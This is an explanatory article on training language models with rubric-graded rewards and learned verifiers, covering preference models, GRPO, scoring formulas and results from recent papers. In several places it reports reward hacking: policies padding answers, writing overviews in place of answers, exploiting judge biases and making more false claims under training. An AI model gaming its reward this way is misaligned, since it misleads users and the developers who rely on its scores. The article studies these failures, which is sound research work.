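# Rubric-graded feedback and learned verifiers for training language models: what they cost to design and what they teach

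## What are rubrics and learned verifiers, and why train models on them?

A rubric is a set of explicit criteria for grading work. A teacher uses one when marking an essay separately for argument, evidence and spelling. For a language model, the rubric is usually a short list of statements about a single response, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", each with a number for how much it matters. A second model, the verifier, checks which statements are true of the response. It can be a general-purpose model working from instructions or a learned verifier, which developers have trained on labelled judgments. Since 2025, developers have used these grades as rewards for training models, mainly on tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as giving medical advice or writing long research reports.

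### Training by reward

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large untuned model that continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers correct this with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

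The model being trained is called the policy. In the standard set-up for a chatbot, the policy receives a prompt, writes a whole response, and gets one reward for all of it, so what it learns depends heavily on how that reward is assigned. GRPO, a common method, draws several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response scores the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The reward is only a stand-in for what developers want, and a policy trained hard enough on it will produce high-scoring responses that nobody would call good. This failure is called reward hacking, and developers often try to limit it by adding a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

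In the first generation of chatbots it came from human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors compared responses to some 33,000 prompts, ranking between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking breaks down into pairwise preferences: this response is better than that one. The researchers then fitted a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score r. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

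P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When the scores are equal, the predicted chance that people pick A is 50%. It rises to about 73% when A scores 1 point higher and about 88% when A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores so that the gaps fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

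Human judges preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The labels were noisy, though. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels they had not been trained on.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, needs no reward model. In Lambert's example, the problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, software tests check the response. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the method under that name, and it became central to the reasoning models that followed, including DeepSeek R1. A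 fixed rule is harder to fool than a neural network, so, as Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, developers can run training for longer and on more data before it goes wrong.

Some questions have no reference answer to match, such as a son's question about his father's chest pain or a client's question about whether a contract clause will hold up in court. Two competent lawyers can cite different cases, weigh them differently and both deserve a good mark. RLVR can check only fragments of these answers, such as whether a cited case exists.

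Preferences do cover these tasks, since a lawyer can compare two memos and say which is better, but the label doesn't record the reason. Suppose the lawyer picks a memo because it catches a missed filing deadline, and that memo is also longer and has neater headings. The label is the same whichever feature decided the choice, so the reward model has to learn which one mattered from thousands of other pairs, and it often learns the wrong one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the surface features that such models overfit to.

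Unstated standards cause problems even before the reward model is fitted. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting this usually means paying for new labels. A developer could instead collect separate preferences for each quality of interest, but Wolfe notes that this multiplies the data and requires a reward model for each quality. Writing the qualities down appears to be cheaper.

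### What a rubric contains

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are readable in ordinary language, they have an explicit structure, they divide quality into independent units, and a grader can check each unit separately and get the same result again. The units are not fully independent in practice. For example, Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a request about museum artifacts in which one criterion is clear, well-organized communication, another is precision without needless detail, and a third is a consistent format that helps readability. These criteria overlap, since a rambling answer would probably fail all three.

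Each item of a rubric is a criterion, and its weight is the number of points it carries. Gunjal and colleagues write a rubric as a set of pairs (w, c), where w is the weight and c is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. RLVR is then the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion, "the answer is correct", and a weight of 1.

Suppose a user writes: "My father is 68. For half an hour he has had a tight feeling in his chest, and his left arm aches. Could it be something he ate?"

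| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 5 |
| Explains that chest tightness with arm pain can be a sign of a heart attack | 3 |
| Advises that the father rest until help arrives | 1 |
| States that the cause is probably indigestion | −3 |

The criteria with positive weights are presence criteria, which add points when a response contains something. The line about indigestion is an absence criterion, and a response that meets it loses points. The weights also reflect a medical judgment, since the instruction to call for help earns more points than the explanation and the advice to rest combined.

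A grader could mark the reply "This is most likely heartburn, but call an ambulance now to be safe" in several ways. A holistic grade is a single overall rating, perhaps 6 out of 10. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions on a scale, so the reply might get 4 out of 5 for safety, 2 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. An atomic rubric, like the one in the table, consists only of yes-or-no questions, and here the verdicts are yes, no, no, yes. Chen and colleagues take these levels from educational assessment and treat the holistic grade as a precursor of the rubric rather than a full rubric. Atomic criteria leave the grader much less room for interpretation, but they don't capture degrees of quality. A response that mentions emergency services in its last line earns the same 5 points as one that opens with them, unless the criterion specifies the position.

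This rubric is prompt-specific, so its four criteria would be no use for grading an answer about a skin rash. A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt and therefore needs general items such as "the response contains correct information", which leave the verifier to work out what the correct information is. Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained on a fixed generic list did worse than policies trained on rubrics made for each prompt. They attributed this to the requirements and common mistakes that generic criteria miss. Writing a rubric for each prompt requires many more criteria. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of models on 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. According to Lambert, a common compromise is to start from a general rubric for a whole domain and have a model add the details for each prompt.

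### Writing a rubric and applying it

Writing a rubric and applying it are separate jobs, and a person or a model can do either. A schoolteacher does both. For HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria and a model does the grading. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write rubrics with access to reference answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to grade. People can also grade against criteria that a model drafted. In a project Chen and colleagues describe, experts corrected model-written drafts, and the shared rubrics then raised agreement among the human graders.

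In training, a model almost has to do the grading. The medical training set in *Rubrics as Rewards* holds about 20,000 prompts with 7 to 20 criteria each, and the policy wrote 16 responses to every prompt. Judging each criterion separately would take between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts for one pass through the data. The rubrics need writing only once, so projects that can afford expert time tend to use it for that.

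The two jobs also fail in different ways. If the chest-pain rubric had no line about emergency services, even a perfect verifier would reward an essay on heart disease that never mentioned them. A verifier that accepted "see your doctor this week" as a call for emergency help would reward dangerous advice, however well the criterion was written. A low score alone does not show which failure occurred.

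A verifier can be prompted or learned. A prompted verifier is a general-purpose model given the criterion, the response and instructions to judge, while a learned verifier is trained on examples of correct verdicts, usually from people. Lambert thinks most developers don't need to train their own, except for tasks that depend on private information, because the leading models already get extensive training in judging. But prompted judges have known biases, and Wolfe's list includes favoring long answers and the judge's own writing. Over millions of verdicts, a policy has many chances to discover these biases.

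### From the classroom to the reward signal

The word "rubric" comes from the Latin for red ochre, the pigment medieval scribes used for headings and instructions. In education, a rubric is a scoring guide, typically a table of criteria with a description of each level of achievement. Teachers use it to mark work, and students use it to plan what they write. The model being trained usually can't plan with the rubric, because it receives only the prompt and later the reward.

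Developers were training language models on written standards well before 2025, using fixed lists of rules that were mostly about safety. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used 23 such rules to train DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, including "Do not offer financial advice." Each human rater saw a single rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on these judgements to estimate the probability that a dialogue breaks a particular rule, which makes it an early learned verifier. Sparrow's reward combined the rule scores with the score of an ordinary preference model. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, though it did worse on some rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice,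 for which the team had collected less data.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced all human labels for harmfulness with a model's judgments based on roughly ten written principles. The model first used the principles to criticize and revise its own responses. In a later stage, it picked the better of two responses according to a principle. These choices, combined with human labels for helpfulness, were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. Part of the case for this method was that ten principles are far easier to read and understand than tens of thousands of preference labels. But the principles affected the reward only through the labels, and the policy still received a single number from a preference model.

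Mu and colleagues objected that an instruction such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the judging model to decide what counts as harmful. Their Rule-Based Rewards, published by OpenAI in 2024, are much closer to a present-day rubric. The method split a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, for example that the response contains a short apology, or that it criticizes the user. A prompted model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The reward was the usual reward model's score plus a weighted sum of these estimates, with the weights fitted to rankings of sample responses. The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. On 518 hand-labelled responses, the smallest model judged propositions correctly 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the largest 94%. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the policy trained with these rewards scored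 97.1, against 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained for helpfulness alone, so the gain over helpfulness training alone was small.

All three systems applied the same rules to every prompt, or to every prompt of a given type. This suits safety, where a company wants uniform conduct, but works badly in medicine, because the criteria for a good answer about chest pain have little to do with those for a rash. Wolfe describes a gradual move to prompt-specific criteria as the instructions given to judging models became more detailed, first in evaluation, where HealthBench is the prominent example. Lambert connects the use of such criteria in training to the success of RLVR, which led researchers to look for something nearly as checkable for prompts without a checkable answer. In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues used grades from prompt-specific rubrics as the reward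 for training in medicine and science, without a preference model.

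## How does a graded rubric become a reward?

Training against a rubric repeats five steps for every batch of prompts:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The verifier judges every response against the criteria.
3. A formula combines the verdicts on a response into one score.
4. GRPO compares the scores within each group and gives every response an advantage, a number that is positive for responses above the group's average and negative for those below it.
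5. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

The rubric enters only at steps 2 and 3. The rest is the same reinforcement learning that developers use for mathematics and code.

### Combining the verdicts

Judging tends to take up most of the running time. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the verifier receives a separate request for each criterion and returns a yes or no with a short justification. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues request all the verdicts on a response together. Each training step still requires 2,048 requests, because it covers 64 prompts with 32 responses each.

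Two formulas for combining the verdicts are common, and they differ in how they treat absence criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a response credit for every fault it avoids:

R_credit = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

The alternative subtracts a penalty for every fault committed and divides by the positive weights alone:

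R_penalty = (weights of positive criteria met − absolute weights of negative criteria committed) / (sum of positive weights)

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents the penalty version as the standard choice and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

The chest-pain rubric has weights of 5 (call emergency services), 3 (explain the warning sign), 1 (advise rest) and −3 (blame indigestion). The divisor is therefore 12 for R_credit and 9 for R_penalty. Suppose the policy writes four replies:

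| Reply | Content | R_credit | R_penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says to call and explains the sign | 11/12 = 0.917 | 8/9 = 0.889 | +1.24 |
| B | Says to call, explains the sign, advises rest, but blames indigestion | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/9 = 0.667 | +0.58 |
| C | Only explains the sign | 6/12 = 0.5 | 3/9 = 0.333 | −0.41 |
| D | Empty | 3/12 = 0.25 | 0/9 = 0 | −1.40 |

Under R_credit, the empty reply earns a quarter of the maximum, since a reply with no words in it cannot blame indigestion.

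### From scores to an update

GRPO computes the advantage of a response as

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

With R_credit, the four replies have a mean of 0.604 and a standard deviation of 0.253, so A's advantage is (0.917 − 0.604) / 0.253, or 1.24. With R_penalty, the mean is 0.472 and the standard deviation 0.337, and A's advantage is again 1.24. The other replies' advantages also match, so the table lists them in a single column. They match because, for this rubric, R_credit is always 0.75 × R_penalty + 0.25. Subtracting the mean removes the 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.75. The unearned 0.25 that D receives under R_credit therefore does not affect what the policy learns here.

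It does have an effect elsewhere. If a developer used raw scores to pick out hard prompts, prompts with many absence criteria would look partly solved before the policy had written anything. *MetaRubric* (2026) avoids this by subtracting a fixed offset from the weighted sum before dividing. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so R_credit would make the updates for this prompt a quarter smaller than R_penalty would.

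Clipping also breaks the equivalence. Take a fifth reply that says only that the cause is probably indigestion. Its R_credit is 0, below the empty reply's 0.25. Its R_penalty is −0.333, which clipping raises to 0, the same as the empty reply, so training doesn't favor an empty reply over dangerous reassurance. Empty replies are rare in practice, but clipping gives the same reward of 0 to every response whose penalties outweigh what it earned. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes a training run from November 2026 whose reward also counts faults as penalties and has a floor of zero.

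The update gives every token in a response the advantage of the whole response. Training raises the probability of A's tokens and lowers the probability of D's, but an update gains nothing from moving a token's probability beyond a set limit. Bhattarai and colleagues set the limit at 20%, so once a token in A is 1.2 times as probable as when the policy wrote it, raising its probability further brings no gain. B scores above average, so the update reinforces all of it, including the sentence blaming indigestion. The policy can learn to drop that sentence only by comparison with other responses that give the same good advice without it.

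### Groups that teach nothing

If all four replies had scored 0.75, each score would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the prompt would provide no learning signal. Identical scores are common when rewards can only be 0 or 1. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the chance that all G responses in a group succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and G = 8, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that this happens in 43% of groups.

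Partial credit helps because one failed response can be better than another. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard compared a binary reward with a graded one for training a small model that rewrites search queries. The graded reward blended retrieval quality with a four-criterion rubric. Responses in the same group received different scores in 6.5% of groups under the binary reward and in 44% under the graded one. Even with the graded reward, more than half of the groups had identical scores and gave the model nothing to learn from. Some of the improvement must also come from the retrieval half of the reward.

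A single criterion can fail to provide a training signal in the same way. *CompoWorld* (2026) splits the GRPO update into one term per criterion, and the term is zero whenever all responses in the group meet the criterion or all miss it. If A, B, C and D had all told the user to call emergency services, the most important item in the rubric would have had no effect on the comparison. *CompoWorld* gives more weight to criteria that the policy seldom meets. With this reweighting, the policy's smoothed evaluation score reached about 0.75 near step 110, compared with 0.70 without it.

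Different failings can also produce the same score. The chest-pain rubric allows 16 patterns of verdicts but only 11 values of R_credit. Reply C, which never says to call for help, ties with a reply that says to call and to rest but blames indigestion. Such ties are a known drawback of counting yes-or-no verdicts. A verifier could give graded scores instead, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that criteria with equal weights can then contribute unequally, because the verifier may separate good replies from bad by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another.

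*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of points with a statistical model of the kind used in educational testing. The model estimates quality from the pattern of verdicts, taking into account how sharply each criterion separates the responses. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, this improved results by 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO.

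### One score for the whole rubric

A developer can also have the verifier read the prompt, the response and the whole rubric and return a single rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation.

This approach is attractive partly because it lowers cost. Each response needs only one request, however long the rubric is, which is why *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses it. A verifier given all the criteria at once can also take account of how they interact. Its score might reflect that B's diagnosis of indigestion undermines B's advice to call an ambulance, whereas the weighted sum just subtracts 3 points.

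However, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the final score is harder to trace to particular criteria. The scale is also coarse, so with ten possible ratings and 16 responses in a group, some must tie.

Explicit aggregation has a statistical argument in its favour, which Bhattarai and colleagues set out. If the verifier's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, they partly cancel in the weighted average, and the variance of the error shrinks by a factor of

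(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For R_credit on the chest-pain rubric, this is 144/44, or about 3.3, so its four unequal criteria reduce noise about as well as 3.3 equal ones would. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A verifier that overrates a confident tone will probably err in the same direction on every criterion, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that such errors don't average out.

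### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two kinds of aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps in each domain, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Explicit aggregation used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, so it followed the logic of R_credit. As baselines, they trained the same model on two rewards without a rubric. For the unaided rating, the verifier scored the response from 1 to 10, and for the reference rating, it scored the response against a reference answer.

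Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with the unaided rating, it raised scores in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It did only slightly better than the reference rating.

A follow-up experiment on HealthBench shows where the gain may come from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using implicit aggregation for the rubric rewards:

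| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Unaided rating | 23.9% |
| Reference rating | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, made with reference answers | 35.9% |

A rubric without a reference answer did about as well as a reference answer without a rubric, and combining them added roughly 4 points. So much of the best rubrics' advantage over the unaided rating seems to come from access to a good answer. In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final test, so part of the 31% gain could reflect that model's biases. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but the gain there is much smaller.

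The weights mattered little. In another test on the same 1,000 prompts, the policy scored 37.2% with full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 37.2% without the pitfall criteria. With only the essential criteria, it scored 34.9%. The number of criteria apparently mattered more than their weights, at least for model-written rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at anticipating the mistakes a pitfall criterion should catch.

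They also tested whether rubrics make a smaller model usable as the verifier. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the policy scored 26.7% when trained on rubric-guided ratings and 22.0% when trained on unaided ones. The rubric-guided score was close to the 27.9% reached with GPT-4o-mini and rubrics. Rubrics helped much less with the larger verifiers, adding only 0.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model (25.0% against 24.9%) and 0.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

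A separate test supports the claim about small verifiers more clearly. Verifiers of several sizes rated about 3,000 pairs, each with a clinician-approved answer and a copy that a model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped every verifier score the better answer higher, and the smallest ones gained most. But rubrics are well suited to catching planted faults such as a missing warning, so they may help less on natural responses.

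Bhattarai and colleagues, in work presented at ICML 2026, gave the verifier more information. They used a model to turn roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. During training, the verifier received the passage behind each question, but the policy did not. The policy therefore had to answer from what it had already learned, while the verifier could check the policy's claims against the source.

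The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, improved from 26.1% to 71.7% of the available points on questions it had not trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers drawn from the same documents reached 41.8%. However, a single model graded the answers in both training and testing, and nobody had yet compared its grades with human ones.

The tests with answer keys are stronger evidence. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond, from 50.1% to 52.9% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GPQA questions have four options, so the starting model did no better than guessing. The GPQA gain is 16 more correct answers out of 198 from a single training run, which is encouraging but doesn't give a precise estimate of how much the method adds.

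### Using the scores to choose pairs

All of these systems call the verifier throughout training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that grades responses before training. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user instructions. The policy writes two responses to each instruction. The large model scores each response from 0 to 100 on every item 25 times, and the method averages those scores. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, a small program also scores the response, and the method averages its score with the large model's.

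In each pair, the researchers choose the response with the higher weighted average of item scores. They then keep only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, because the policy would learn little from near-identical responses. Finally, they use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the policy to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, without a separate reward model. If A and B from the chest-pain example formed a pair, A would be the chosen response, but DPO would not use the size of the difference between their scores.

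The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct performed after DPO on pairs from three sources: a leading reward model (Skywork), the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist, and the checklists. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness.

| Source of the pairs | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
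|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge without checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence for checklists because they use the same judge. Training on the judge's preferences improved the policy when the judge used a checklist, but made it slightly worse on every test when it didn't. The paper's title overstates its results, since Skywork did better than checklists on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, although it made the policy worse on FollowBench. Skywork also predicts human preferences better than the checklist scores do, which suggests that accuracy at predicting preferences is a poor guide to how useful a reward will be for training.

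Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while training took about 3 hours. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. Early policies also showed a minor form of reward hacking, sometimes producing an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers had to add the same criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct and relevant answer.

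### Showing the rubric to a teacher

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the verifier from training. Its method, RGSD, relies on models doing much better when they can read the rubric before answering. On one set of medical prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 33% without the rubric and 78% with it.

RGSD uses two copies of the same model. The student gets only the prompt, while the teacher gets the prompt and the rubric, and the teacher's weights never change. The student writes a response. At each position in it, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the response so far, and training pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Suppose the student has just written "This is most likely". A teacher with the chest-pain rubric should give "heartburn" a low probability, so training corrects the student at the word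 where the mistake would begin, whereas GRPO would give the whole reply one number.

The researchers tested RGSD against GRPO on four Qwen models, with GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's verifier and the stronger GPT-5.4 as the final grader of both. RGSD improved scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most results come from single runs, so these averages are best read as a tie. Each method did better in some individual cases. On HealthBench, for example, Qwen3-4B gained 3.4 points from GRPO and nothing from RGSD.

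RGSD's reduction in verifier use is clearer than any difference in quality. GRPO needed about 1.0 million verifier requests for the medical prompts and 1.6 million for the science prompts, while RGSD needed none. RGSD also avoided much of the padding that GRPO encouraged in the two Qwen-2.5 models, where responses from GRPO's best versions were 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. In an audit run by a model, the share of false claims in Qwen-2.5-7B's medical answers rose from 30.5% to 45.1% under GRPO and to 35.1% under RGSD.

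The method's gains are limited because the student only imitates what the same model does when it can see the rubric. On average, it recovered about 20% of the benefit of seeing the rubric in medicine and 11% in science. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, GRPO matched RGSD in medicine and beat it in science, by 39.2 to 35.9. Developers can also combine the two approaches, and *RuACT* (2026) includes a baseline that adds a rubric-reading teacher to GRPO.

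The verifier's cost may not matter much for a small project. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a 50-step training run in which the verifier cost about $12 in total. The run used roughly 320 prompts, with an average of about seven criteria each.

### Use by model developers

Developers of the largest models have published much less detail. The survey of rubric-guided training covers the technical reports on DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but these reports only partly describe how rubrics were used. Kimi K2's developers, for example, describe a critic that judges the model's own responses against rubrics. Outsiders cannot tell how much rubric rewards contributed to these models without seeing the criteria, their weights and the results of comparable runs that did not use rubrics.

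*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* describes its settings in more detail. In its two rounds of rubric training, the model generated eight responses per prompt, each up to 65,536 tokens long, and GPT-5.4 Mini judged every criterion. Criteria tied to the main purpose of the task had a weight of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on how severe a failure would be. The training ran on 64 H200 GPUs.

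## Does one rubric annotation carry more signal than a preference or a single score?

The case for rubrics rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a person who marks a response against ten criteria provides more information than a person who picks the better of two responses. The second is that a verifier can apply a written rubric to any number of new responses, while a preference label covers only the pair the annotator compared. Either claim could be true without the other. For instance, lawyers might find a rubric slow and awkward to apply, but it could still be worth writing if a verifier used it to grade a million responses.

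### Counting bits

Information theory measures a label by how hard it is to predict. If a yes-or-no question gets the answer yes with probability p, each answer carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 0.5. So a preference carries at most 1 bit, ten yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 10, and a rating from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3.

Ten criteria probably carry less than ten bits. When 90% of responses meet a criterion, the verdict carries only 0.47 bits, because a grader who answered yes without reading would usually be right. At 99%, it carries 0.08 bits. Ten independent criteria that each pass 90% of responses carry 4.7 bits in total, not far above the 3.3-bit limit for a single ten-point rating.

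Correlation between criteria lowers the total further. Suppose 50% of replies to the chest-pain question tell the user to call emergency services, 50% explain the warning sign, and the two verdicts match in 90% of replies. The pair then carries 1.47 bits instead of 2, because knowing one verdict helps predict the other. Ten criteria that always passed or failed together would carry no more information than a single criterion.

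Preferences can carry more information per response when annotators rank several responses at once. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine at a time, which gives at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, or about 2 per response. Grading nine responses on ten pass/fail criteria could in principle give 90 bits.

All these totals include noise. A grader who tossed a coin would produce a full bit per verdict and reveal nothing about the response. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each picked the better response with the same probability and made errors independently, that probability would be about 84%, and one label would carry only 0.36 bits about which response is better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models inattention as one cause of such noise. In its theory, the information in a preference label grows with the square of the annotator's attention,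 so halving the attention leaves a quarter of the information, and relabelling the same pairs just as carelessly does not make up for the loss. Presumably inattention also reduces the information in verdicts on the last few items of a long rubric.

### How much criteria overlap

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the scores on five criteria probably measured only two or three underlying qualities. The correlation between data integrity and correct execution was 0.74, and even the least related pair, data integrity and presentation, correlated at 0.45. Each criterion still added distinct information to the decision to accept a piece of work.

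Some of the overlap between trait scores comes from the graders. A grader who likes an essay tends to score it higher on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimated how much scores on different traits moved together beyond what real differences between essays would explain. On one set of essays, the median model judge had a halo of 0.19, while two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the median model judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

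Yazdani and colleagues, whose reward treats verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, tested how many criteria training needs. In their model, a criterion is most informative when a response has an even chance of meeting it. If the chance is 90%, a criterion that separates good responses from bad equally sharply provides about 54% as much information. The method therefore judged only the half of the criteria it expected to be most informative about the current responses, and the policy came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full rubrics. With full rubrics, the same method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points, so halving the criteria seems to have lost nearly all of that gain.

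### What a preference leaves out

What an annotation is about matters more than how many bits it carries. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the labels fit "prefer large" and "prefer red" equally well, and more such labels wouldn't help. The paper's method attaches a short reason to each label and trains the reward model to explain the preference through features related to that reason. Under changes such as swapping the colours, its reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines. In robot tasks, though, the reason can often be a single visible feature, which is rarely possible for a legal memo.

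Adding reasons to a preference label can also hurt learning. According to the theory in *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), reasons reduce the number of labels needed only if they contain little information that doesn't help predict the preference. In its experiments, general reasons worked better than detailed ones, and irrelevant reasons hampered learning. Rubric criteria about side issues may also hamper learning.

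A preference label also doesn't record how strongly the annotator prefers one response. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably find the best model from such labels alone. For example, one model may be better at a medical question and another at a spelling question. A developer who cares mostly about medicine and one who cares mostly about spelling would label both prompts identically but want different models. The researchers asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response, which added roughly 6 to 10% to the time per label. In a small test where annotators could also judge whole models, training on these amounts favoured the model they wanted in 90.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for plain preferences.

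Rubric points solve only part of this problem because they weight the criteria within a prompt but not the prompts themselves. Both common reward formulas divide by the available points, and GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so a prompt about chest pain gets no more weight than a request for a limerick.

### Comparisons on equal terms

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of fine-grained labels and preferences in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Workers read model-written answers to factual questions. For the fine-grained labels, they marked irrelevant passages, false statements and missing information in one answer. For the preferences, workers from the same group compared four answers in all six pairings. Each task took about 6 minutes per question. In that time, the preference task yielded up to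 4.6 bits, the information in a ranking of four answers, rather than the one bit from a single comparison.

The researchers trained three reward models on the marked errors and one on the preferences, then used each set to train a small policy. On 200 test questions, annotators rated the answers from fine-grained training better overall than those from preference training in 30.5% of cases (61 questions) and worse in 24.5% (49), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in completeness was clearer, with fine-grained training better in 19.5% of cases and worse in 9.5%. Preference training also made answers more irrelevant or repetitive than the starting model's, but fine-grained training did not.

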